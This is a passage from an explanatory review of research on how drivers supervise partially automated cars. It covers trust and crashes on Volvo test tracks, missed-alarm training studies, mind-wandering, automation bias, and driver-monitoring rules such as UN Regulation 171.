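However, the drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit a car may find it easier to say "I thought it would brake" than "I froze". Drivers who steered late may also have inferred from their delay that they had trusted the car. Pipkorn and colleagues accept that the link between trust and crashing may not be causal. High trust also cannot be the whole explanation, since 25 drivers who reported it avoided the object.

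The setting may also have encouraged people to wait. They knew they were in a study on a test track, with staff in the back seat, and could reasonably have doubted that anyone would let them crash. A driver on a public road has less reason to expect a rescue.

### Trouble for both explanations

The drivers had learned about objects in the lane and nearly all of them were looking at the road, yet 28 percent crashed. Neither lack of knowledge nor lack of attention easily explains these crashes.

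In the invented example of a very good course on system limits, drivers who were paying attention recognised 95 percent of failures. In the Volvo experiments, where almost everyone was at least looking, 72 percent avoided the object. Recognising that a situation calls for action evidently takes more than having been told about such situations. A driver can agree in a classroom that the car may not avoid objects, but still expect it to avoid the one ahead after it has handled everything for half an hour.

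The results still offer some support for either explanation. All the drivers had learned the system's limits, so the experiments can't show how many would have crashed without the lesson. Some of the 55 who didn't crash may have avoided it because of the lesson.

Some drivers also showed signs of poor attention well before the obstacle appeared. Pipkorn and colleagues describe an analysis by Tivesten and colleagues, which found that 70 percent of the drivers who crashed had looked relatively little at the road ahead during the half hour. Drivers who stared at the centre of the road were also more likely to crash, as were those who responded slowly to the attention messages. The drivers who crashed looked up in time to see the object, but they may have been less ready to work out what it meant. Looking at the road in the last few seconds is therefore weak evidence that a driver has been paying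 attention.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study of cars that let drivers take their hands off the wheel, also measured looking and acting separately. People supervising the automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later than people driving manually, and had less time to spare. The study found little reliable difference in when they first looked at the hazards. The one significant difference was for a pedestrian who did not step into the road, and the researchers suspect it was a false positive.

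### Why a driver might wait too long

Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay with predictive processing, a theory that *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2017) had applied to driving. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will detect. When a prediction is wrong, the person either revises it or acts to make the situation match it, for example by braking.

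An object straight ahead looks bigger as the car approaches it. For an object of width *w*, seen from a car moving at a steady speed *v* with *t* seconds left before impact, the angle it fills in the driver's view grows at a rate of roughly

growth rate = w / (v × t²)

Halving the time left makes the image grow four times as fast. Someone driving manually soon finds this growth alarming. A driver who expects the car to brake also expects the object to grow for a while and then stop growing, so the early part of the approach looks normal. Little time is left once that expectation is clearly wrong. When the typical high-trust driver on the Volvo track began to steer, the object was growing about three times as fast as when the typical low-trust driver did.

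Pipkorn and colleagues cite an earlier simulator experiment that fits this account. Drivers whose adaptive cruise control failed without warning braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, who had no reason to wait for the system to brake because it never brakes for the car in front.

The theory has more trouble explaining why 25 drivers trusted the car and still avoided the object. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that these drivers were tracking the car in front from moment to moment, while those who crashed were monitoring the road only in a general way and had to start predicting the car's movements again. The drivers who crashed did show surprise later than the trusting drivers who avoided the object, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers also concede that much the same pattern would appear if some drivers simply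 took longer to react to an object growing larger in their view.

If mistaken predictions are an important part of the problem, a driver needs to stop expecting the car to cope, which is harder than learning a fact about the car. Seeing the car fail is an obvious way to change that expectation.

### Drivers who had met the limits

Simulator studies from Munich, published in *Human Factors* in 2026, tested how drivers handled a silent failure after several drives. Forty-five people made five drives with automation that they had to supervise, and the researchers reminded them of this duty each time. Some had encountered limits that the system announced, while the others had encountered none.

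| During the silent failure | Had met no limits | Had met announced limits |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision | 8 | 4 |
| Crashed | 2 | 1 |

The result among the 22 casts doubt on whether reminders of responsibility are enough. In DeGuzman's experiment, a video with that message reduced long glances at a tablet. But in Munich, more than a third of the people who had met none of the system's limits came close to a collision, even though they had heard such a message repeatedly.

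Those who had met limits did better, but it is hard to know why. The researchers ran the two groups months apart and did not assign people to them at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. If having met limits earlier made no difference, a gap at least as large as eight against four would still occur by chance almost one time in five.

Announced limits could also teach drivers to rely on warnings. Each one is evidence that the automation is imperfect, but also that it warns the driver when it reaches a limit. A driver who learned mainly the second point would be less prepared for a silent failure. The figures show no sign of this, though the groups were too small to rule it out.

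### Missed alarms in a simulated spacecraft

The best comparison of warning people about a failure with letting them experience one is a Berlin study, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008). Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When a fault occurred, an automated aid normally raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the system themselves by clicking on readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had two simple side tasks.

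The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and warned them to check it. During practice, it worked perfectly for about half of them and failed to report two of the ten faults for the rest. The experimenter went over their records after each 20-minute unit to make sure they knew what they had missed.

Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, gave no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and diagnosed the last one wrongly. The analysis covered 23 students.

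| | Warned only | Warned and met missed alarms in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute when nothing seemed wrong | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to catch the first fault without an alarm | 80 percent | 18 percent |
| Failed to catch the second | 22 percent | 18 percent |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

The warning alone did little to prepare people for the first missed alarm. By the second, the warned group did almost as well as the other group, most likely because its members had now experienced a missed alarm too. Most of them had handled the first one badly, so people can apparently learn from a failure even when they catch it late. Each group had about ten people, so one person changes these percentages by roughly ten points, but the difference between the groups at the first missed alarm was too large to attribute to chance.

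The comparison slightly favored practice over warnings. The students were told only that failures might occur, whereas some of them saw exactly what a failure looked like during practice and got feedback on finding it. A specific warning, such as "The alarm may stay silent, so check the tank levels even when all seems well", might have worked better than a general one. The Volvo drivers did get concrete examples, but no group of them had met the failure beforehand. A fairer test would be to describe a particular failure in full to one group and let another group meet it.

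### What a failure does not teach

Students who had experienced missed alarms were no better than the other group at catching the wrong diagnosis. They had learned that the aid might overlook a fault, but this did not make them more suspicious of its diagnosis when it found one. Before the wrong diagnosis appeared, both groups had checked on average about 60 percent of the readings they needed to verify the aid's conclusions.

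An earlier experiment from the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues describe, found the reverse. People who had received wrong diagnoses from the aid during practice later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been told it could fail. But they did not watch the system more closely when the aid was reporting nothing.

This is sensible in one respect, because a person who can tell a reliable function from an unreliable one does not have to check everything equally. But it means training has to include a failure of each function, as Bahner and colleagues recommend. That is feasible for an aid that does two things, but a car has many more ways to fail. A driver whose car has drifted across faded lane markings may watch the steering more carefully afterwards and still assume that the car will brake for a stopped lorry.

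Lessons may spread further than this in some systems. Bahner and colleagues mention an older study by Muir and Moray (1996) in which distrust of one function spread to another. If the experienced drivers' advantage in Munich was real, it would be another example, because they had met limits with a warning and then faced a failure without one.

Experience may also fail to help people who check but do not take in what they see. About 20 percent of the Berlin students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes a later experiment with the same kind of task. The researchers stopped the simulation immediately after people had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asked what they had seen. Five of the 11 who accepted it had looked at all the necessary readings, but four of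 those five seemed not to have properly taken them in. The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The drivers on the Volvo track had a different problem if, as they said, they saw the object and expected the car to avoid it. In both cases, a record of where people looked would suggest good supervision.

### How quickly does the lesson wear off?

Reichenbach and colleagues designed their experiment partly to find out what happens when a long run of good performance follows a failure. They told 88 engineering students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check its diagnoses. Half of them received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before it made a mistake that all the students faced.

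| Followed the wrong diagnosis at the end | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 9 of the 44 people with no earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had experienced one. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review that Manzey co-wrote, claims that training cannot prevent automation bias. This result qualifies that claim, because experiencing a single failure made the errors much rarer, though it did not eliminate them.

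After 20 correct diagnoses, spread over about two hours, the difference between the groups had shrunk from six people to one (right-hand column). The lesson may have worn off. The change may equally be chance, because the numbers are tiny and part of it came from people who had not met an earlier failure doing better after the longer run.

In the same session, people's trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure. It partly recovered over the next ten or so correct diagnoses but never reached the level of the group that had met no failure. Over the whole two hours, however, the people who had met the failure looked at 97 percent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 percent for the other group. People can evidently regain much of their confidence in a system and still keep checking it.

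Drivers may not keep the habit as well. In this experiment, an alarm sounded each time there was a diagnosis to check, whereas a driver has to keep checking without a prompt. Two hours is also very short compared with the life of a car. In ordinary traffic, a driver may see adaptive cruise control slow down correctly 20 times in one trip, so the longest run of successes in the experiment could correspond to less than a day's driving. The earlier finding that drivers forget limits they never experience suggests that experiencing one helps them remember it, but it doesn't show how long the memory lasts.

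### Failures at a steady rate

People do not necessarily supervise a system better when it fails more often. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people a simple flight simulation with two manual tasks and an automated monitoring task. The automation was supposed to detect malfunctions, and the people had to catch any it missed. Its reliability stayed high or stayed low through four half-hour sessions for some people, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

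After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were catching far fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. Some of the people with constant reliability had poor automation throughout, so they had plenty of failures to learn from. People may settle on a fixed amount of checking when nothing seems to change. Or they may have learned little from failures they never noticed, which would fit with why the Berlin researchers carefully pointed out missed faults during practice.

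When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not the system's reliability changed. The lapses in this study therefore arose when other work competed for attention, as a phone can for a driver. This result explains less about the Volvo crashes, where drivers were looking at the object and did not act.

A car's reliability also changes, for instance when it leaves a motorway for a road with worn markings. But a commuter who uses the automation only on an easy stretch of motorway may see the same good performance every day. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, a four-week field trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist, found that one group often drove hands-free and used their hands for other things from the start. The researchers suggest that driving mostly where the system performs well may have encouraged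 this. These drivers were also learning from experience, but nearly all of their experience was of the system working well.

### Supplying the experience

Drivers can't safely meet a stopped lorry at full speed for the first time on a public road, so training by experience would need a simulator or a test track. It would also have to make drivers wary of the system without discouraging them from using it. In the Volvo experiments, low trust was associated with timely responses, but Pipkorn and colleagues warn that drivers who trust a system too little may not use it.

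A tutor can also explain the system while the driver is using it. *Supporting Drivers of Partially Automated Cars through an Adaptive Digital In-Car Tutor* tested such a tutor over several driving sessions. Its users showed less inappropriate reliance on the automation in every session and took over better in the first. By the last session, they showed some signs of trusting the automation too little. The tutor still told people about the system, but it did so while they could see what the car was doing, which may give a description some of the effect of experience.

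What people learn from a failure probably also depends on how it ends. The Berlin students who missed an alarm saw a life-support system go badly out of range, whereas Walter Huang may have learned from his two quick corrections that his car's fault was easy to put right.

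## Does it help to know that one's own attention will lapse?

Knowing that one's attention will lapse helps in some situations, mainly when something prompts people to act on what they know. Drivers who know they have become complacent say they still read email at motorway speed, and airline pilots let their minds wander while they monitor a flight. In one experiment, training about automation bias made people less likely to follow a computer's wrong instruction, but no more likely to notice a fault that the computer had missed.

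Knowing one's own weaknesses is different from knowing a system's limits. A driver who expects to stop concentrating after 20 minutes can plan a break or put the phone out of reach, whatever the car's faults are. Without such a plan, the driver has to notice the lapse as it happens, which is hard because noticing it takes attention.

### What experienced users say about themselves

Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on how people keep track of what is happening around them, published an account in 2017 of her six months with a Tesla Model S. Few drivers can have known more about how automation affects attention. Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues write in *Acclimatizing to automation* that Endsley felt more aware with the automation on because she could spend more time looking at traffic and signs. But she also reported losing attention, and her trust in the car grew over the months. Biondi,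 Lohani and colleagues (2018) add in *80 MPH and out-of-the-loop* that her mind sometimes wandered, which delayed her responses to unexpected events.

Endsley was the only participant and could record only the lapses she noticed. Her expertise evidently did not prevent them, though it may have made them rarer.

Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla drivers for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*. The drivers had used Autopilot for just over two years on average, and nearly a third were engineers. Forty-six talked about complacency or taking their eyes off the road, and 15 about letting their minds wander or nodding off. One had gone 44 miles without looking up. Another sometimes looked away for a couple of minutes on long straight stretches, and told the interviewer, "I know you shouldn't do that".

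Several of these drivers had rules for when a lapse was acceptable. One had nodded off on long, empty highways but would "never do that when there's cars around". A rule like this can govern a decision to look away, but it is little use once the driver is asleep, because a sleeping driver can't check for other cars.

Most of the interviewees also had Full Self-Driving Beta, an unfinished Level 2 system that worked on city streets. Tesla had emailed them a warning that the system might do the wrong thing at the worst time and told them not to become complacent. Nordhoff and colleagues found no evidence of complacency with this system. One driver estimated their attention at 80 percent of normal with Autopilot and 200 percent with the Beta.

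The warning may have helped keep drivers attentive, but the system's mistakes probably helped more. One driver took over 43 times on an 11-mile round trip, or about once every quarter of a mile. City streets also demand more attention than highways. Whatever the cause, drivers who knew the same things about themselves behaved very differently with the two systems.

The interviews can't show how common any of this is. The drivers were enthusiasts, Tesla had selected many of them for the Beta programme, and some may have played down their worst habits. Nordhoff and colleagues still conclude that understanding a system correctly does not guarantee using it safely.

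As the software improves, drivers have fewer mistakes to keep them alert. Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 is so good it's making me dangerously complacent* is by a journalist who had tested every version of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving and had often corrected them in dangerous situations. Version 14 was good enough to make the journalist complacent anyway. People can apparently recognise such a gradual change in themselves, which is easier than noticing a particular lapse as it happens.

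In *My Self-Driving Car Crash*, Krikorian (2026), who had run Uber's self-driving car division, describes crashing into a wall while his Tesla was driving itself through residential streets. He blames the crash on having been lulled by years of good performance. But he had his hands on the wheel and tried to take over, and he doesn't know exactly what the car did, so it is unclear how much a lapse of attention contributed.

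### Relying on the car because attention is poor

Some drivers respond to their own poor attention by leaving more to the car. For *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026) interviewed 60 Australians whose cars had various kinds of driver assistance. One driver used adaptive cruise control when a little tired because it would probably react faster than they would, "even though I know I probably shouldn't be driving".

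The same driver once stopped at traffic lights, couldn't remember doing so, and then realised that the cruise control was on and had stopped the car because the one in front had stopped. At other times there was no car in front, and the driver had to brake quickly on noticing a red light. The driver knew about this limit and saw it as a reason to be careful, but responded to feeling tired by switching the system on.

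Twenty-two of the drivers Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed described relying too much on Autopilot, often as a backup for when they were tired or distracted. One mentioned using it after "a few too many drinks". Another feared falling asleep for a second or two at night and felt safer with the system on.

That driver may have been right. A car that stays in its lane during a two-second sleep is safer than one that drifts off the road, if nothing else goes wrong. The comparison changes if the backup persuades people to make trips they would otherwise postpone. Forty-four interviewees linked Autopilot with long road trips, and one described driving for 18 to 20 hours and arriving wide awake.

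Noticing a lapse can also make people more careful, but only after the lapse has happened. One driver had attached a weight to the steering wheel to stop the car's reminders to hold it. After 17 or 18 hours of driving, the driver nodded off briefly, woke up and decided to take the weight off.

### Pilots' wandering thoughts

Pilots know that monitoring is part of their job, and they train for it. Stephen Casner and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler studied what pilots think about while monitoring.

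In a study published in 2014, researchers interrupted 18 airline pilots flying a Boeing 747 simulator to ask what they were thinking about. Automation gave the pilots more time to think ahead. With the higher of two levels of automation, 56 percent of their thoughts were about the wider flight, compared with 29 percent at the lower level. But when everything was going to plan, 21 percent of their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight, compared with 7 percent when something was going wrong. The share of unrelated thoughts was highest, at 25 percent, when the pilots were not interacting with the automation.

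The pilots spent most of their spare attention on flying, which is fairly encouraging. They also had fewer unrelated thoughts when there was a problem to deal with. However, a problem can only have this effect after the pilot notices it.

In a second study, *Vigilance impossible* (2015), Casner and Schooler examined missed events among pilots doing routine monitoring. The pilots did not get steadily worse over time, unlike many people in laboratory tests. They missed things when other tasks interrupted them, and when nothing interrupted them, their minds wandered a great deal. They often saved their mind-wandering for moments when it would do little harm, but if no such moment came, their minds wandered anyway and they missed things they were supposed to catch.

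The pilots' timing suggests that skilled people can manage their own attention to some extent. Doing so works best when the task has predictable quiet periods, as a flight often does between altitude checks. A driver supervising a car can't rely on such periods, because a stopped lorry can appear at any time.

### How often do people notice that their minds have wandered?

People often notice that their minds have wandered only when someone asks. In reading experiments, Schooler and colleagues told people to report every time they caught their minds wandering. The researchers also interrupted them at random and regularly found that their minds were wandering but they hadn't reported it.

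In a similar study of driving in 2017, Carryl Baldwin and colleagues had a small group of volunteers drive the same monotonous simulated motorway on five days and answer occasional prompts. The volunteers' minds were wandering at about 70 percent of the prompts, and they had been aware of it in only about 65 percent of those cases. They were driving manually, and the figures depend on their judging correctly, a moment later, what they had been aware of.

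People may also find it harder to notice their lapses when they lapse more often. In another reading experiment, people who had drunk alcohol were more than twice as likely as sober people to be thinking about something else when researchers interrupted them, but they caught themselves doing so no more often.

Biondi and colleagues looked for this problem in partial automation on a real road. Twenty-two people drove a Tesla along a quiet interstate in Utah, once manually and once with Autopilot. Every five minutes, a small motor on the driver's arm vibrated, and the driver had to press a switch and say whether they had been fully attentive, aware that their thoughts were elsewhere, or lost in thought without realising it.

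| | Manual | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Average response to the vibration | 0.88 seconds | 1.07 seconds |
| Average heart rate, beats per minute | 75.0 | 72.1 |
| Self-reported mind-wandering | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Drivers using Autopilot responded more slowly and had lower physiological arousal. Video showed some of them yawning or struggling to keep their eyes open. But they did not report significantly more mind-wandering. The researchers suggest that having too little to do made the drivers worse at judging their own state.

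That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. People can become sleepy and slow without thinking about anything else, so their reports may have been accurate. Asking them every five minutes, on a three-point scale, could also miss a modest increase in mind-wandering.

A newer study at Macquarie University in Australia had similar results. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) reports that people using driving automation overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond, but recognised hazards more slowly than people driving manually. George Nasser, who led the study, told Scimex that drivers monitor the automation less as their trust in it grows (*Vehicle automation can leave drivers “out of the loop” and at risk*). Drivers who wrongly feel ready are unlikely to act on a general belief that "people get complacent", because it doesn't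 seem to apply to them at that moment.

This also affects how much weight self-reports deserve. Among the Tesla drivers that Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed, 47 said that Autopilot made them more aware of their surroundings. Some may well have been right, since they had more time to look around. But one used the time to count how many other drivers were on their phones, and that kind of awareness may not help with an object in the lane ahead.

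### Why an informed driver may choose to look away

Some lapses are deliberate, and better self-knowledge wouldn't necessarily stop them. Take an invented driver who knows that a car's automation fails once every 10,000 kilometres, at unpredictable points. At 30 metres a second, or about 67 miles an hour, a five-second glance at a phone covers 150 metres. The chance that a failure begins during that glance is

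150 m ÷ 10,000,000 m = 0.000015

or about one in 67,000. Now suppose that the driver takes 20 such glances on each of 500 trips a year, which makes 10,000 glances. The chance that a failure begins during at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.000015)^10,000 ≈ 0.14

or about 14 percent a year. Each glance looks safe, and the driver has correctly judged the risk of each one. But together they add up to 1,500 kilometres a year of driving without looking.

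At this rate, about 64 percent of such drivers would get through three years without a failure beginning during a glance. By then, each would have looked away 30,000 times to read a message or change a song, with no bad result. That experience encourages the habit of looking away and works against any warning.

The 14 percent is not a crash rate, because some failures are harmless and a driver may look up in time to deal with others. Drivers also tend to look away on easier stretches, where failures may be less common. The example shows only how someone can accept a large yearly risk through small decisions that each seem reasonable. Drivers might find the yearly figure more persuasive than the system's failure rate, but they would still decide each time whether to look away.

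Drivers can cancel the benefit of better automation by watching the road less. If the car failed once every 100,000 kilometres, the same glances would carry a yearly chance of only 1.5 percent. But if the trips averaged 30 kilometres, a driver who responded by never looking at the road would be back at about 14 percent.

*Trust in Autonomous Vehicles* reported high levels of trust in Autopilot among the Tesla drivers surveyed. In another survey, which Heikoop and colleagues describe, 121 Tesla owners reported that the automation often failed, but they had learned that the failures usually did no harm and did not regard them as risky. Most of them also said that it was important to stay alert and to know the system's limitations.

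Looking away also has an immediate benefit. Edwin Hutchins, Casner's co-author on driver training, told Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits* that nobody would buy a partly automated car just to monitor the automation. He thinks people want these cars so they can do more of the things that already distract them. If so, a lecture on complacency warns these drivers against something they bought the car to do.

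The choice can still change, as it did when responsibility-focused training reduced long glances in DeGuzman's small experiment.

### Warning people about automation bias

The EU's AI Act expects people who oversee certain AI systems to remain aware of automation bias, so it matters whether awareness reduces the bias. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* ruled out training as a cure. Results were more mixed in experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which did much to establish the idea of automation bias.

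People supervising automation can make two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the automation even though better information is available.

In a 1999 experiment, students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. The researchers told those who had an automated aid that the gauges were perfectly reliable but the aid was not. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97 percent of events. Students with the aid responded correctly to only 59 percent of the same events when it failed to report them. They also followed its wrong instructions about two-thirds of the time. Knowing in general that the aid could be wrong did not prevent these errors.

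The researchers then tried teaching people about the bias itself. In an experiment with students working alone or in pairs, published in 2000, this training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. That makes sense if people need a prompt to use what they know. A computer's instruction to shut down an engine can remind someone that the computer may be wrong, but there is no such reminder when the computer gives no alert, as in most of a car's silent failures.

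Working in pairs did not help either. Two people were as likely as one to miss an unreported problem or follow a wrong instruction, possibly because each relied on the automation or the other person to catch errors.

The training did less for professionals. In a 2001 study of airline crews, neither explicit training about automation bias nor on-screen prompts to verify the automation had any detectable effect. Crews are hard to recruit, so studies of them are usually small enough to miss a modest benefit. A short lesson also might not change habits the pilots had learned over years of flying. But such training is meant for people more like pilots than students, so this result counts against relying on it.

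In both this study and an earlier one, some pilots who received a false message about an engine fire later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there. A pilot who sincerely remembers checking has no reason to suspect bias, even after a course on the subject.

### Does having to explain oneself help?

In the most encouraging of these experiments, also published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Those accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer automation-related errors than students who were not accountable.

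Accountability may work better than a warning because it applies throughout the task. A student who expects to explain every decision has a reason to check the gauges even when the computer gives no alert. What people have to account for also matters, because someone who must justify a slow response has a reason to hurry and may check less.

Professional pilots again responded differently. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling pilots they were accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots already answer for their flying every day, so an extra interview with a researcher may have added little. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them careful, or careful people may be more likely to feel accountable.

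Drivers are accountable too, but mostly after something has gone wrong, so the hypothetical driver with the phone would probably go three years without having to explain a glance. The students expected to have to explain an ordinary session, whether or not they had made a mistake.

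## What keeps supervisors attentive when knowledge does not?

Attention monitoring can shorten long glances away from the road, and rest breaks can restore attention, but the person is still supervising a machine. Other designs reverse the roles, so that the person drives and the machine intervenes when needed. In a Dutch simulator experiment, people driving this way looked away from the road much less than people supervising automation. None of these measures can show whether a driver who is facing the road is thinking about it.

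### Sensing hands and eyes

Cars infer attention from the driver's hands, eyes and head. A torque sensor measures twisting force on the steering wheel, so it detects a hand only if the driver turns the wheel slightly. A touch sensor detects the contact itself. Software can use a camera facing the driver to estimate where the driver is looking, and start a timer when the driver is looking anywhere other than the road, the mirrors or another area that matters for driving.

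Steering-wheel torque is a poor measure even of where a driver's hands are. In the month-long study of 14 new Autopilot users, Mueller and colleagues found that drivers had at least one hand on the wheel before about half of the first-stage reminders to steer. Drivers also cleared 126 reminders with a knee or another body part.

Keeping a hand on the wheel may still help supervisors respond when automation fails. Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, asked 26 students at Delft University of Technology to supervise simulated automation while doing a memory task on a laptop. Two stationary obstacles appeared about a minute apart, and the automation did not react to either. Ten of the 13 students with their hands off the wheel did nothing about the first obstacle, compared with 2 of the 13 who kept one hand on it. Both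 groups looked away about three-quarters of the time, so holding the wheel did not make people watch more. The researchers think it may have primed them to steer.

At the second obstacle, two people in each group failed to respond. Having just run into a fallen tree had apparently helped the hands-off group as much as keeping a hand on the wheel had helped the others. On the Volvo test track, where nearly everyone was looking at the road, keeping hands on the wheel did not prevent crashes.

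### How long may a driver look away?

UN Regulation 171 sets minimum standards for Level 2 systems in the EU and some other countries, but not in the United States. Its original text, published in 2024 on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires cars to monitor the driver's hands and gaze. It sets these deadlines for a driver who keeps looking away while the car is moving faster than 10 km/h.

| Seconds looking away | What the car must do by then | Distance covered at 30 metres a second |
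|---|---|---|
| 5 | Tell the driver to look at the road | 150 m |
| 8 | Repeat this more strongly, with sound or vibration | 240 m |
| 13 | Tell the driver to take control | 390 m |
| 18 | Begin bringing the car to a safe stop | 540 m |

Carmakers may warn drivers sooner or skip stages. The first request to put hands back on the wheel must come within five seconds of the driver letting go, or within ten if the car can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road. This is much stricter than the older European rule, which allowed 15 seconds before the first warning and a minute before the system switched itself off, and did not require cars to monitor gaze (Mütze, 2024, *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*).

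Mütze, an automation specialist at the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, argued that five seconds was still too long. He pointed to research on everyday driving in which looking away for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. A separate EU rule on distraction warnings allows only 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h, though the warning systems need only detect drivers looking down towards their lap or feet. The two-second figure may overstate the danger when automation is working, because the car keeps steering and braking while the driver looks away. It is more relevant when the automation has failed without warning the driver.

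NHTSA's data include 109 frontal Autopilot crashes with an estimate of how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. In 50 of them, that time was less than five seconds. A driver who looked away just as such a hazard appeared would have hit it before a five-second timer ran out.

Short glances are another weakness. Regulation 171 lets carmakers decide how long a driver must look back at the road to count as attentive again, as long as it is at least 0.2 seconds. If a monitor used only these minimum figures, a driver could look away for four seconds, glance up for 0.2, and repeat this indefinitely, spending 95 percent of the time looking away without getting a warning. The regulation does require carmakers to deal with repeated short glances, but does not specify how.

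This weakness mattered in the San Antonio crash. In April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked US regulators to require monitors that warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, and that can tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it.

European rules are coming to rely more on tracking drivers' gaze. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed rules that let a car overtake without the driver's confirmation and, on motorways, with the driver's hands off the wheel. ETSC objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that eye tracking can't show whether a driver's mind is elsewhere. UN members adopted the amendments in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

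China's representative asked whether there was evidence that earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), the answer was that each round of amendments added new uses and was not meant to fix safety problems. That does not answer the question, and the working party's chair invited countries to send safety data.

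GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises a further draft from May 2026 that would add an assessment of changes in gaze direction. This might catch drivers who stare at the centre of the road, a habit linked to crashes on the Volvo track. But a driver can look around while thinking about something else, or watch a hazard and wrongly expect the car to brake.

### How drivers adapt to reminders

Mueller and colleagues' study, a joint project of MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit, examined how drivers responded to reminders over a month. They drove 2020 Teslas that sensed torque on the steering wheel. A message and a flashing light on the central screen prompted them to apply force to the wheel. If they did not respond, the car added sounds, and finally slowed down and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

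| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Drivers learned to respond before the warnings became unpleasant, but they also learned how much they could do before then, and they replaced a few long lapses with many shorter ones. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1, and the share spent looking away from both the road and the car's display was 9 points higher. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

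This is probably an improvement, because a driver who looks up every few seconds has more chances to notice a hazard, but it falls well short of constant supervision. The reminders also distracted drivers, who spent 77 percent of the time looking at the road just before a first-stage reminder and only 56 percent during it, mostly because they looked at the screen showing the message.

Lockouts seem to have discouraged the most persistent misuse, but the evidence comes mainly from one driver, who had 12 of the 16 lockouts. All 14 drivers had reminders, so it is unclear how they would have behaved without them. The researchers also examined only the periods around reminders, which leaves out whatever drivers did when the car had no reason to issue one. They suggest that cars should warn sooner and escalate faster for drivers who keep triggering warnings.

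### Breaks, test signals and feedback

Rest breaks address a different problem, which is that attention fades during a long watch. In Mackworth's clock test, half an hour of rest fully restored detection after half an hour of watching. Employers can have two people take turns, but must then pay twice as many watchers.

A driver alone in a car has nobody to take over, so they have to stop to rest. Switching the automation off for a while is easier and may slow the decline in attention, since Biondi and colleagues found that responses worsened less over time in manual driving. But manual driving doesn't give a tired driver any rest, and it takes away the automation's help with steering.

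Shorter watches also don't help if the supervisor never intended to pay attention. Walter Huang crashed after only 19 minutes on Autopilot, so a half-hour limit on each stretch of automation would not have affected that trip.

Real failures are rare, so some workplaces insert test signals for supervisors to find. In airport security, software adds fake images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags and then tells screeners whether they caught them. This gives screeners more to find, which helped people in laboratory training, and lets managers see who is missing things.

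The method is much harder to use in a car. Suppose a system needs its driver once every three hours and the carmaker adds a test every ten minutes. The driver would have about 18 extra events to respond to for each real one. But the carmaker can't safely stage a failure to detect a stopped lorry. The car could show a harmless symbol and time the response, but this would train the driver to look for symbols. Hands-on reminders already work a little like such a test, and the drivers in Mueller and colleagues' study learned to satisfy them by nudging the wheel without supervising any better.

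Feedback has a similar limitation. Telling Mackworth's watchers how they were doing reduced the decline in their performance, and the practice that helped the Berlin students catch a later fault included feedback on the faults they had missed.

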